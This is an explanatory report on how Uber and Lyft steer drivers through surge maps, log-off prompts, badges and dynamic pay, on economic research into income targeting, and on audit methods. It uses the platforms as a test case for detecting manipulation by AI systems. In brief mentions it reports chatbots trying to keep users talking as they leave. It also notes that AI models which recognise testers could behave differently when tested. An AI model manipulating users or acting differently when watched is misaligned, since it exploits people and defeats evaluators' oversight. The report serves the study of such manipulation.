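# Gig platform nudging as a test case for detecting AI manipulation

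## How gig apps steer workers, and what would count as manipulation

Ride-hail and delivery platforms, of which Uber is the best known, match customers with drivers and couriers through a phone app. These workers have no supervisor in the usual sense. Software assigns jobs, sets the price of each one, records how the worker responds and sends messages suggesting what to do next. Researchers call this algorithmic management. For over a decade, drivers, academics, regulators and courts have tried to find out how this software works and whether some of what it does amounts to manipulation. They have mostly had to investigate from outside the companies, using screenshots, pay records and legal requests. People who test AI language models for manipulation now face a similar problem, and there is a longer record of attempts to solve it for gig platforms.

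### One shift

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) gives the fullest early description of the driver's side of the Uber app. It draws on about 1,350 items gathered from five online forums for Uber drivers between December 2014 and September 2015, and on long interviews with seven drivers. The material shows what was on the screen, but it cannot show how common a complaint was because, as the two researchers acknowledge, drivers who post on forums may hold stronger opinions than most.

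When an Uber driver goes online, the app shows a map with some districts in yellow, orange or red, where fares are temporarily higher because riders outnumber cars. Uber calls this surge pricing. The company has the position of every logged-on driver and every request, but the driver sees only the colours, so she cannot tell how many others are heading for the same red area. Drivers in the study described arriving together and watching the surge disappear. Reaching the area does not guarantee the higher fare either, because the price depends on the passenger's location. A driver in a zone at 3.5 times the normal fare may get a request from a neighbouring zone at 1.5 times. Some of Uber's messages also advertised predicted demand in the same wording as measured demand.

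The driver then waits for a job, usually without pay. *The human price of dynamic pay*, an April 2026 report by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, cites research in which riders and drivers reported spending an average of ten hours a week waiting for jobs. The platform has data it could use to estimate how long the wait will be, but the driver does not.

When a request arrives, a countdown starts. Drivers in 2015 had about 15 seconds to answer, and Mehmet, a London driver in the TUC report, described having six. In 2015 Uber showed neither the destination nor the fare until the driver had accepted, so a driver could travel 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile, as one in Raleigh, North Carolina, described. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, from which Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, so a trip that short paid the driver at most $3.20 before fuel.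 Hiding the destination has a legitimate purpose, because it stops drivers from turning down passengers based on where they are going.

A driver can refuse jobs, but only within limits. Uber's policies in 2015 required an acceptance rate of 80% or 90% and a low cancellation rate (5% in San Francisco), and drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips risked "deactivation", meaning suspension or removal from the app. Each acceptance or refusal also gives the platform evidence of the driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will take a job. She learns much less in return, and cannot check whether refusing one job affects the next offer. In Australia and New Zealand, Uber rewards drivers who have Gold status or higher and keep their acceptance rate at 85% or above by showing them a trip's duration and direction before they accept it.

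After the trip, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. According to Rosenblat and Stark, Uber averaged the last 500 rated trips, and a driver needed roughly 4.6 to stay on the app. Uber keeps the individual scores and gives the driver an average and a weekly report. Drivers in the study saw their ratings fall when they hadn't changed how they drove. When a driver tries to go offline, the app may show a message that demand is high, with a prompt to confirm.

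### From rate card to dynamic pay

Uber couldn't simply tell drivers where to be and when, because it treated them as independent contractors. In 2015 it was fighting a class action in California by drivers who argued that they were employees, and fixing their shifts or ordering them to take jobs would have supported their case. Uber could still choose what drivers saw and what each job paid, which Rosenblat and Stark call "soft control". Their clearest example is the hourly guarantee, which worked like a work schedule. Uber offered drivers a guaranteed rate, such as $22 an hour, typically on the condition that they opted in, accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour.

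Steering matters because gig platforms and their workers want different things. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that drivers favour the surge prices that come when cars are scarce, while Uber does best with plenty of cars, short waits and low prices.

For years, Uber drivers could check their pay with a calculator because Uber published a rate card, which set an amount per mile and per minute. At the New York rates of September 2015 ($2.15 a mile and 40 cents a minute), a trip of five miles and twenty minutes came to $18.75, excluding surge and any fixed charges. In Austin ($1.10 and 18 cents), the same trip came to $9.10. Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that it kept, was generally 20% to 30%, plus a booking fee.

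Dynamic pay replaces the formula with an undisclosed algorithm that sets the driver's pay for each trip. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) described the introduction of "upfront fares" in 24 US cities, and Axios' *Uber expands trip transparency for drivers* (2022) reported a wider US rollout that July. Uber tells drivers that these fares don't depend only on fixed time and distance rates and can reflect other factors, such as demand at the destination. In Romania, it also tells them that they cannot switch back. The TUC dates the change in Britain to 2023. Uber's commission there had been a nominal 25%, but since then its share has varied from trip to trip.

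In exchange, the request screen now shows drivers an estimated fare and the pickup and drop-off points, as Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2022) announced for some Californian cities. One of Rosenblat and Stark's interviewees had demanded this seven years earlier. But drivers lost any way to work out what the fare should have been. Some drivers told Uber they were happy with the extra information, while others who had tried the feature reported lower fares. The information is also of little use without time to read it. Under a companion feature called Trip Radar, Uber shows one trip to several drivers and gives it to the first who accepts. One driver told The Markup that he usually had a second or two to decide.

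Dynamic pay is different from personalised pay. A fare can change with the hour, place and traffic and still be the same for any driver there. Pay is personalised when it differs between workers for the same job because of data about each of them, such as which offers they took last week. Critics call this algorithmic wage discrimination, and whether Uber practises it is in dispute. The TUC's definition of dynamic pay also covers pay that is "potentially personalised". That suits a campaign to end the whole system, but evidence that pay varies does not by itself show that it is personalised.

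### Nudges, games and manipulation

"Nudge" and "gamification" are both neutral terms. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing the payoffs. Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts some dishes at eye level. The red on a surge map is a nudge, while the higher fare it signals is an ordinary incentive. Gamification is the use of game features such as badges, levels, streaks and targets to shape behaviour at work. Uber's Gold and Platinum tiers, for example, are levels.

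Manipulation does imply it, at least in ordinary speech, but manipulation is much harder to define. A workable definition is influence on a person's choices that serves the influencer and is either covert or exploits a weakness. This definition leaves open a disagreement about which of those last two conditions makes influence manipulative.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) divides manipulation into four parts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if changing the person would raise its score on whatever its designers built it to maximise, even if it never acts on that incentive. To assess intent, an investigator has to ask whether the system behaves as if it were pursuing the change or causes it by accident. Covertness depends on how aware the person is of the influence and how it works, which varies from one person to the next.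 Assessing harm requires a baseline against which to judge whether the person is worse off. The paper's definition of manipulation uses incentive, intent and covertness, and leaves harm out.

Susser and colleagues also treat covertness as central. They define manipulation as hidden influence that is intentionally imposed, and it need not involve lies. Minnesota once truthfully told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, and they argue that this was plausibly manipulative if the purpose was hidden. Other philosophers think this account leaves out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as standard cases of manipulation, and the people subjected to these notice them. The entry describes a rival account by the philosopher Robert Noggle, on which manipulation works by inducing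 a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or a choice the person makes against her own better judgement because the pressure wore her down. On that view, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. The entry also notes that it doesn't have to leave the target worse off, since people sometimes manipulate someone for that person's own good.

A gig app could send two messages with the same wording, both truthfully stating that demand is high in the city centre. The first goes out at six on a Friday evening, while the second appears only when a driver taps the button to go offline.

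Incentive does not distinguish the log-off message from the Friday notice, because the platform gains from another hour's driving either way. Intent seems to, because the driver's decision to stop triggers the log-off message, and it is hard to think of a purpose for that timing except to change the decision. But the Friday notice would be just as purposeful if software had picked its recipients for their record of responding. The Friday notice may also be the more covert of the two. A driver at the log-off button can see that somebody wants her to keep driving, while a driver reading the Friday notice may not know that two thousand others received it, or that the platform sends no notice on evenings when going home would be sensible. She may therefore draw a false conclusion about her own prospects even though every word of the notice is true. Harm depends on how the next hour goes and what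 she would otherwise have done with it.

Susser and colleagues found Uber's actual stay-online notifications not manipulative, since they were neither hidden nor closely targeted, but found the heat maps that mixed predicted with measured demand clearly manipulative. They would reconsider the notifications if Uber sent them when a driver was desperate and based the earnings goals on her bills. On Noggle's account, however, the log-off prompt manipulates a driver if she has decided she is too tired to go on and it gets her to drive against that judgement, even though the prompt is not hidden. The wording is the same in all these versions. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on who received the message, what triggered it and what the drivers then did, and a screenshot shows very little of that.

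### What the evidence has to answer

Any claim that a platform manipulates its workers therefore breaks up into four questions:

1. Does the practice exist?
2. Does it depend on the individual, so that data about a worker change what that worker sees or earns?
3. Does it change what people do?
4. Is it hidden from them, or against their interests?

A yes to one of these questions does not establish a yes to the next, though it is easy to assume it does. A screenshot of a log-off prompt shows that the prompt exists, but not whether every driver gets the same one. Two drivers may see different fares for the same trip simply because one is further from the pickup, without the platform using any data about their habits. A prompt tailored to one driver may have no effect on her; "Don't chase the surge" was standard advice to newcomers on the forums. A message can also influence workers openly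 and to their benefit, as when a higher fare on New Year's Eve brings out people who are glad of the money. The answer to a later question can also be yes when the answer to an earlier one is no. A platform could quietly cut everybody's pay by the same amount, which would be hidden and harmful but not personalized.

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept". To say that someone manipulated a person implies that the attempt worked, as "deceive" does and "lie" does not. Because effects on the target are so hard to establish from outside, they mostly write about manipulative practices instead, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

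### Ways of looking inside

Investigators have these methods to choose from:

- Interviews and forum studies collect what workers report and the screenshots they kept.
- In a live audit, researchers record what a working system shows its real users.
- In a sock-puppet audit, they run artificial accounts and record how the system treats them.
- A matched-account test compares what two or more accounts see at the same time and place.
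- In a lab user study, volunteers use the system or an imitation of it under controlled conditions.
- A simulation replaces the people with a model of how people respond.
- Pooled pay records let analysts compare many workers' trips and earnings.
- Data subject access requests oblige a company to give individuals a copy of the data it holds about them.
- Regulators and courts can compel a company to produce documents or explain its systems.

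Carroll and colleagues compare four methods: live audits, sock-puppet audits, lab studies and simulations. In a sock-puppet audit, the researcher controls what the system is told about a fake user. This can show how the system treats an individual, but not how it affects people, because the fake user has no behaviour to change. A live audit involves real people but gives the researcher little control. Lab volunteers also react to the system, but they don't depend on the work for a living, and a simulation is only as good as its model of a person. Sock-puppet audits are also harder to run in gig work, because a fake driver still needs a licence and a car.

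Access requests are made under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 13 requires an organisation that collects data from a person to tell her, at the time, what it will use the data for, on what legal ground, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. If it makes solely automated decisions about her, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets her later request a copy of her personal data and the same explanation of automated decisions, and the organisation must normally reply within a month.

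Article 20, on data portability, is narrower but in some ways more useful. It entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the data they provided, which they can pass to someone else. This right applies only if the organisation processes the data by computer, and does so under a contract or with the person's consent. European data protection authorities read "provided" to include what a company observes, such as a driver's location, but not what it infers, such as a score.

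Article 22 restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and involve no meaningful human input. A company may still make them if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the decision. Whether Article 22 applies therefore largely depends on how serious the effect was and whether the employee who approved the decision actually considered it.

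## Uber's prompts, badges and earnings targets

The best-known account of how Uber steers its drivers is Noam Scheiber's investigation "How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons", published in the New York Times in April 2017. It drew on interviews with several dozen current and former Uber officials, drivers and social scientists. One of its main examples is a message Uber showed drivers as they tried to stop work. The message relies on the idea that drivers aim to earn a set sum each day, which economists had been debating for twenty years.

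### What the Times reported

At 7:13 a.m. on New Year's Day 2016, Josh Streeter, an Uber driver in the Tampa area of Florida, tried to log off. The app showed him a message headed "Make it to $330", which said he was $10 short and asked whether he was sure he wanted to go offline. Below it were two buttons, with "Keep driving" already highlighted. This account comes from a passage that Manne (2017) quotes in order to rebut it in *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*. According to The Ladders, a careers site, such messages came with a picture of a gauge whose needle was just short of a dollar sign.

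The claimed mechanism is that people work harder once they have a goal, especially a close one, even if somebody else picked it. Nothing in the message suggests that Streeter had chosen $330. Iwan Barankay, a management professor whose comments appear in Wharton Magazine, used the same technique on himself as a doctoral student, counting down to the next round number while he typed hundreds of surveys into a spreadsheet. The message cost Uber almost nothing. If it worked, Uber had one more driver available and took its commission on any trip he found, but he was not guaranteed a trip. Some chatbots also try to keep people talking when they are about to leave.

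A second practice, forward dispatch, removes that moment. The app offers a driver the next trip before she has finished the current one, much as Netflix queues the next episode. This shortens passengers' waits and keeps drivers on the road substantially longer at busy times, which both Uber and Lyft, its main American rival, wanted. Forward dispatch is said to work as a default, because drivers have to decide to stop but not to continue. At first, trips came so quickly that drivers complained they could not stop to use a toilet, and Uber added a pause button. The queue started again once a driver logged back in and accepted a ride. Jonathan Hall, an Uber economist, described the aim of the default as "we want you to do as much work as there is to do".

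Uber also used badges and milestones, but to reduce driver turnover. Uber's own figures, cited by Rosenblat and Stark, showed that only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. In 2016, many new drivers were quitting before their 25th ride, when they would have qualified for a signing bonus. Uber's data scientists noticed that drivers who got that far were much less likely to quit, so the app began congratulating drivers on being almost halfway there. But drivers who reach 25 rides may simply be the ones the job suits, in which case encouraging others to reach 25 would not keep them.

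Badges for excellent service or great conversation cost Uber even less than a bonus. They supposedly work through the "ludic loop" found in games such as Tetris and Candy Crush, in which a player repeats an action because it occasionally brings a reward and another is always just out of reach. One Florida driver in Scheiber's article had collected a dozen badges and made less than $20,000 in a year.

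Uber also sent messages urging drivers towards busy places and times. Rosenblat and Stark found many of these in the forums they studied. A text in the Dallas–Fort Worth area said that happy-hour demand was extremely high "right now", and an email in New Orleans told drivers to get ready for a big weekend. The messages present what Uber wants as a fact about demand, which gives the request the authority of data. They also raise hopes of a surge, which some drivers followed as if it were a lottery; one wrote of waking up dreaming of it. Uber gains by having cars in place before passengers ask for them, but drivers lose out if the passengers don't come. When one driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when "everything is dead", a support agent replied that the forecast used data from previous years and would never be completely accurate.

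Shen (2017) points out in *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* that the company has a conflict of interest with its drivers, because it may try to balance supply and demand by keeping them working in areas that are less lucrative for them.

### Testing the wording

In the clearest experiment in the Times investigation, Lyft tried to move new drivers from quiet periods to busy ones. It told some drivers how much they would gain by switching from a Tuesday to a Friday, and others how much they were losing by staying with Tuesday. The difference in pay was the same, but the second message persuaded more drivers to switch. Behavioural economists explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Lyft decided not to use the loss message.

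The Ladders reports which wording worked best, but not by how much or how many drivers saw each one. The result also may not hold in other settings. Barankay had tried loss framing in his own experiments and found that "it made no difference at all". He thought very few techniques of this kind are robust.

There is even less public evidence about the effect of Streeter's prompt. To measure it, Uber would have to show the prompt to a random half of the drivers who tap the log-off button and compare how long the two halves keep working. Only Uber was in a position to do this. Manne remarks that it is "anyone's guess" whether the highlighting or the order of the buttons changed what anybody pressed, and on the public evidence he is right.

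### What insiders and forums can prove

Scheiber relied heavily on what people told him, while Rosenblat and Stark relied on forum posts, screenshots and a few interviews. A year before the Times article, Rosenblat and Stark published a screenshot of a log-off message, but it could not show why Uber sent the message. Explaining that took officials such as Hall, who described the default as a way of getting drivers to do all the work available. His statement was evidence of intent that watching the app from outside could not have provided.

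Neither kind of source shows how often the prompts appeared or what they changed. Some drivers told Rosenblat and Stark that they doubted the claims of high demand. Others kept driving after such messages, sometimes despite considerable fatigue, which endangers other people too, but they might have kept driving without the prompts. A former employee who remembers that a feature "worked" may be relying on an internal chart that nobody outside the company has seen.

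The evidence on individual targeting is also thin. Streeter's message included his own earnings, but it does not show whether Uber chose $330 based on his behavior on earlier nights or showed every driver the next multiple of some round number. Hourly guarantees are stronger evidence, because Uber's support staff told drivers that it offered some guarantees only to a "specific group of partners" and rotated them to be fair. Uber therefore treated drivers differently, but it did not disclose its criteria. The staff's description fits random rotation as well as it fits selection based on a profile of each driver.

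### Do drivers stop at a target?

The theory behind the log-off prompt dates from 1997, when the economists Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler studied New York taxi drivers. Most drivers leased a cab for a fixed fee for a shift of up to twelve hours, kept the fares and went home when they liked. Standard economics predicts that they will work longer on good days, when each hour brings in more. Camerer and his colleagues concluded that they worked shorter hours on those days, because they quit once they had earned a certain amount.

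Stopping at a fixed earnings target costs drivers money. Suppose a driver always stops at $200. She works 8 hours on a day when she makes $25 an hour and 12.5 hours on a day when she makes $16 an hour, earning $400 in 20.5 hours. She would have earned about $420 if she had split those hours evenly between the two days, and about $440 if she had worked 12.5 hours on the good day and 8 on the bad one.

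Economists measure this behaviour with an elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. A strict target earner has an elasticity of exactly −1, because her hours are the target divided by the wage. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) summarises the 1997 study's results from three samples of 70, 712 and 1,044 shifts. Simple estimates ranged from about −0.19 to −0.62. After a correction for measurement error, estimates from the two larger samples ranged from −0.93 to −1.31.

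Farber also sets out the conditions under which a driver would behave like this. An extra dollar is worth 1 + α to her below her target and 1 − α above it, and each further hour is more tiresome than the last. If pay is very low, she stops before she reaches the target, and if it is very high, she carries on past it. At wages in between, she stops exactly on the target. The ratio of the highest of these wages to the lowest is ((1 + α)/(1 − α)) raised to the power 1/(1 + ν), where 1/ν is the elasticity she would have with no target. For the driver in the example, this range has to stretch from $16 to $25. If ν is 1, a dollar below the target must therefore be worth at least 2.4 times as much to her as a dollar above it.

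#### The case against targets

The estimates have a weakness called division bias. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a shift's income by its length. If a driver earned $200 in 8 hours but the record shows 10, her pay appears to be $20 an hour instead of $25. The error makes the shift look both longer and worse paid, and enough such errors will produce a negative elasticity even if no driver has a target. To address this, Camerer and his colleagues replaced each driver's hourly earnings with those of other drivers on the same day, but they had data on few other drivers.

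Farber repeated the analysis with electronic records of about 5 million shifts by 8,802 New York drivers from 2009 to 2013. Without the correction, and comparing shifts by the same driver, he estimated an elasticity of hours with respect to hourly pay of −0.10. With the correction, he estimated +0.59, meaning drivers work about 6% longer when pay is 10% better than usual. Farber also found that about seven-eighths of the variation in hourly earnings came from permanent changes or from predictable patterns, such as the hour and the day of the week. In later versions of the target theory, drivers adjust their targets to what they expect to earn, so only the remaining eighth could make them stop early.

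Ride-hail drivers look similar. *Income Targeting and the Ridesharing Market* (Sheldon, 2016) used nine months of Chicago data from a company it was not allowed to name, which Scheiber's article identified as Uber, and found elasticities of roughly 0.1 to 0.25. When Sheldon added random errors averaging 15 minutes to the recorded hours, his uncorrected estimates turned negative, which supports the view that bad records produced the original result.

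Sheldon did find a minority of newcomers who behaved like target earners. Their elasticity averaged −0.61 over their first ten shifts and had become slightly positive by shifts 31 to 40. He concludes that new drivers use a target as a rule of thumb but soon learn to stop. Dropouts can't explain the change, because everyone in the group completed more than 80 shifts. But Sheldon selected the group for having negative elasticities over their first 25 shifts, and estimates from so few shifts are noisy. Some of these drivers will have looked like target earners by chance, and their later estimates would have moved back toward the average even if they learned nothing. The group's average elasticity also turned positive soon after the selection period ended. Farber's taxi data give Sheldon's explanation some independent support, since new drivers who stayed in the trade became more responsive to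 pay, and the less responsive ones were more likely to leave.

#### What survives of the idea

Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, point out that Farber's published results still contain negative elasticities for a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers. They also note that the correction both sides use, which relies on other drivers' earnings, cannot separate a good day from a day when something, such as a holiday, affects both pay and people's willingness to work.

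Thakral and Tô look at each decision to stop, using over 170 million taxi trips from 2013. For a driver who has worked 8.5 hours, having earned 10% more that day raises the probability of stopping by 3%. If the extra money came in the last hour, the probability rises by 10%, while extra money from the first four hours has little or no effect. They infer that drivers compare their earnings with a reference point that shifts during the day, adjusting to about 40% of an unexpected change in earnings within an hour and about 90% within four.

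*Rethinking Reference Dependence* (Buchholz, Shum and Xu, 2025) explains the same pattern without any psychology. A long trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx brings in a high fare and leaves the driver somewhere with few passengers. The next hour will probably be poor, so it makes sense to go home. Drivers also take more breaks as a shift wears on, which lowers average earnings on long shifts and makes it look as if low pay causes long hours. The model, estimated on 27.8 million trips from the summer of 2012, has no earnings target but still reproduces both the old negative elasticities and the effect of recent earnings.

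The two teams disagree partly about the facts. Thakral and Tô hold that a good last hour predicts better prospects for the next one, so stopping then would be a mistake. Buchholz and colleagues find that long, well-paid trips predict worse prospects. Their explanation of why drivers stop is more convincing because their model follows what happens to a driver's earnings after each kind of trip. It shows that an earnings target isn't needed to explain why drivers stop, but it doesn't rule out that some drivers have one.

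*An experimental analysis of income targeting* (Brandon, 2019) is a registered trial with 8,603 ride-share drivers, of whom 1,721 would receive an unexpected $40 and the rest a dollar or two. A windfall brings a driver closer to a daily earnings target without changing what she can earn in the next hour, so a driver who works toward a target should stop sooner. The trial was large enough to detect a drop in working time of 0.17 hours, or about ten minutes. The registry lists it as completed in May 2019 but gives no results.

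#### What this means for the log-off prompt

On balance, the evidence is against the claim that most drivers quit at a fixed daily sum. But these studies measure how drivers respond to pay, and none varies the messages they receive, so they don't show that Streeter's prompt had no effect. A driver with no target of her own can still be tempted by a figure that is $10 away, because the prompt supplies the target.

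Platforms may not benefit when drivers have income targets. The Ladders calls income targeting "great for Uber", but a driver who stops at $200 goes home early when demand is high. Bonuses can make this worse by getting her to $200 sooner, and *The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing* warns that targeting can undermine bonuses meant to keep drivers working longer. A company with many such drivers would do better to raise their targets, as a message about $330 does for a driver who had planned to stop at $300.

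The prompt also omits what a driver most needs to know. It shows her earnings so far and the gap to a round number, but on Buchholz and colleagues' account, a sensible decision depends on what she can expect to earn in the next hour. Another $10 could take twenty minutes or two hours, and beginners are the least able to judge which. If Sheldon is right, they are also the most likely to work towards an earnings target, so a prompt might have a real effect on them that doesn't show up in an average over all drivers.

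### The case for the defence

Uber spokesman Michael Amodeo told the Times that the company showed drivers where demand was high or gave them incentives to drive more, but that any of them could stop "at the tap of a button". Drivers do have this flexibility, and they value it. A working paper from March 2017, cited by The Ladders, found that Uber drivers gained economically from being able to change their hours at short notice, which low-paid workers can seldom do.

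Manne, who runs the International Center for Law and Economics, thinks Scheiber made ordinary management sound sinister. He argues that drivers stay out longer because forward dispatch gives them more chances to earn, and that after a trip they "almost certainly" want another fare more often than they want a break. He takes the pause button as evidence that Uber listened. He also defends hiding the destination, because drivers who could see it would compete for the best trips and leave other passengers waiting. His claim that a default hardly matters when drivers can override it with one tap is weaker. David Laibson, the Harvard behavioural economist quoted in the same article, said that defaults of this kind can have a huge influence on behaviour. Manne offers no data against that, and if the default hardly mattered, Uber would have had little reason to choose it so carefully.

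The Quartz reporter Alison Griswold made a simpler objection. Uber had given drivers tips on earning more money, and she would call that a trick only if the advice failed to raise their earnings or if Uber promised incentives and didn't pay them. She wrote that Scheiber had no evidence of either. Alex Rosenblat answered that drivers did report unpaid cancellation fees, unpaid hourly guarantees and phantom requests, which the article had left out. Those complaints meet Griswold's second condition, but they concern broken promises and have no bearing on whether a truthful prompt is a trick.

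Her first condition is too easy to meet, because almost any extra trip raises a driver's total for the day. In the worked example, the driver who stays out for 12.5 hours instead of 10.25 on the $16-an-hour day earns another $36, but those are the worst-paid hours of the driver's week. A fairer test is whether the added time pays as well, after fuel and fatigue, as the time the driver could have worked instead. Lyft's message about losing money on Tuesdays easily passes this test because it pointed drivers towards hours that paid better, even though its wording was the more manipulative of the two. Whether Streeter's prompt passes depends on how busy Tampa was after seven that morning.

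Barankay thought the argument about psychology missed the main point, which was Uber and Lyft's market power. The two companies had the whole market between them, so an unhappy driver had nowhere else to go. This also weakens Amodeo's defence somewhat, because even a driver who can always tap the button and go home can't easily switch to a company that doesn't send the messages.

### Driver games since 2017

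Game features are still part of ride-hail work. *Beyond Riding* (2025), a paper on games that would show passengers what the work is like, lists quests and challenges with cash prizes, as well as badges, points and status programmes. A quest typically pays a bonus for completing a set number of trips, so it is only partly a nudge, because it changes what drivers can earn as well as how the work is presented. Uber's Gold tier is a status programme that rewards drivers with advance information about trips. Neither example shows whether drivers still see a log-off prompt like Streeter's.

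*Beyond Riding* argues that such games draw drivers in at first but then take away their sense of consent and their ability to set limits on their work. It also repeats a claim from earlier work that platforms exploit income targeting to trick drivers into "grinding" through long hours. Economic research from the past decade supports that claim much less than the paper's confident wording suggests.

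Lyft took the opposite approach in February 2024, when it began to guarantee drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay and to show estimated earnings before each ride. It introduced the policy in some markets before others, so researchers could compare them. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) found that drivers then worked more hours, completed more trips and earned more both per trip and per hour. It also found that the guarantee and the added information had separate effects, which suggests that a platform can lengthen drivers' hours by giving them more information.

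## Tests with matched accounts of riders and drivers

A matched-account test can show whether the app treats a driver differently from anyone else, which she cannot tell from her own screen alone. A team of computer scientists ran one on Uber in 2015 with fake passengers, and drivers have since run their own by laying their phones side by side.

### The 2015 audit of surge pricing

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, ran a sock-puppet audit of surge pricing in Manhattan and San Francisco. Every five seconds, Uber's passenger app sent the company's server a message with the phone's location. For each type of car, the server returned the eight nearest cars, the expected wait and the surge multiplier applied to the normal fare. The researchers wrote a script that sent the same messages and saved the replies. They opened 43 accounts, each of which needed a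 credit card. Because the script could report any location, they could simulate passengers across a district without sending anyone there.

The researchers first had to check that all 43 accounts would receive the same information. Between December 2013 and February 2014, they put all the accounts at a single spot for an hour, and repeated this over several days at random places in both cities. Every account saw the same cars, waits and multipliers. They also tested whether so many accounts watching one place might look like demand and push the price up. In places where they expected no surge, such as residential streets at four in the morning, the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour.

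The accounts next had to be spaced closely enough not to miss cars, since each reply listed only eight, but far enough apart to cover more than a very small area. Chen and colleagues started four accounts at one point and moved them apart in four diagonal directions, 20 metres every five seconds, until no car appeared on all four lists. They used the distances travelled to calculate the radius that one account covered, which averaged 247 metres in midtown Manhattan and 387 metres in downtown San Francisco. To be safe, they based their grids on radii of 200 and 350 metres.

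Nobody outside Uber knew how many Uber cars were on the road, so Chen and colleagues tested the method on taxis. New York had published the time and place of every taxi pickup and drop-off in 2013. They replayed a week of those trips in a simulator that returned the eight nearest cabs, as Uber's server did with its cars. Taxis were much denser than Ubers, so this took 172 accounts instead of 43. The accounts detected 97% of the cabs and 95% of the times a cab disappeared because it had found a passenger.

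They then collected the main data in April and early May 2015, over two weeks in midtown Manhattan and two in downtown San Francisco.

#### What they learned about the algorithm

Uber divided each city into surge areas, each with its own multiplier. Chen and colleagues found the borders by looking for neighbouring points whose multipliers always moved together. Somebody had probably drawn the areas by hand, given their odd shapes. Two people a few metres apart, on opposite sides of a border, could face very different fares. Around Times Square, a passenger could have got a lower price 10% to 20% of the time by ordering from the next area and walking there before the car arrived.

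Uber recalculated the multipliers every five minutes. About 40% of surges lasted a single interval, another 20% lasted two, and fewer than 10% lasted more than 20 minutes. This helps explain the complaint on the driver forums that a surge vanished as drivers reached it. A driver who set off as an area turned red and needed ten minutes to get there would usually have arrived too late, even if no other driver had headed there.

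She could not have planned ahead either. The multiplier rose when free cars became scarce relative to pickups and when waits grew longer. But even the team, with far more data than any driver, could explain only 37% to 57% of the multiplier's variation when they tried to predict it five minutes ahead.

Unlike most sock-puppet audits, this one also gave some evidence of how the system affected people, because the server's replies included the movements of real drivers. Chen and colleagues compared periods when all areas had the same multiplier with periods when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 higher than its neighbours'. In the surging area, the share of cars that had just come online was 3.7% higher on average. But in five of the six areas they could study, cars were also more likely to leave, and fewer cars disappeared in the way they do when they pick somebody up. The researchers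 concluded that surge pricing drew in a few more drivers and put off many passengers.

The comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the rest of the audit. Uber raises the multiplier because conditions in an area have changed, and the same conditions, such as bad traffic, may keep drivers away. The team also could not tell whether a driver had found a passenger or switched off the app.

#### Different prices caused by a bug

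In April 2015, some accounts began to receive a different multiplier from the others in the same area, usually for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. About 90% of these episodes affected a single account, and none affected more than five at once.

Chen and colleagues had a long enough record to see that the stray multiplier always matched the one from the previous five-minute interval and reached random accounts at random times. Two passengers who compared phones at such a moment would have seen different prices for the same trip, and might well have concluded that Uber was charging them according to who they were. When the researchers sent their logs to Uber that August, its engineers traced the problem to a bug that gave some customers out-of-date multipliers. Most surges ended within minutes, so the old multiplier was usually lower and the bug saved those passengers money.

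#### What the audit could not reach

The team also tried to sign up as drivers but decided not to sign the agreement Uber required, which prohibited collecting data from the driver app. They therefore learned nothing about the trips and pay that Uber offered drivers. Uber's terms of service also kept Chen and colleagues from publishing their data, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

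The researchers could not fully rule out that Uber had noticed them and was sending false data. They thought this unlikely because Uber never blocked or slowed their accounts, and a company that objected to the study would more plausibly have banned them. Still, any platform that recognises its inspectors can treat them differently from everyone else, and the same problem arises with AI models that can tell when they are being tested.

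Another limit, which matters more for drivers, is that the 43 accounts never ordered a ride, so Uber's software had no history to use. Their perfect agreement during calibration shows that Uber treated new customers alike, but not whether it would have treated new and regular customers alike.

### The thesis of algorithmic wage discrimination

According to the best-known theory of how gig platforms now set pay, as the San Francisco Public Press describes it, the apps use a driver's past activity to work out how little that driver will accept. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, coined the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for this theory.

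Suppose one driver regularly accepts $8 trips across town and another refuses anything under $10. Software that has recorded those choices could offer the next such trip to the first driver at $8 and to the second at $10. Both would probably accept, but the platform would keep $2 more when the first one drove. "Discrimination" here has its economic meaning. Sellers discriminate on price when they charge each customer as much as that customer will pay, and the theory describes a buyer of labour paying each worker as little as that worker will accept. The software doesn't need to know a driver's race or sex to do this, but some groups may be overrepresented among the drivers who need the money too much to refuse a bad offer.

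The thesis also concerns control, since changing the pay for a trip is another way to steer contractors without giving them orders. Dubal told NPR, "They use these pay mechanisms to influence their behavior," a remark Gardner repeats in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*.

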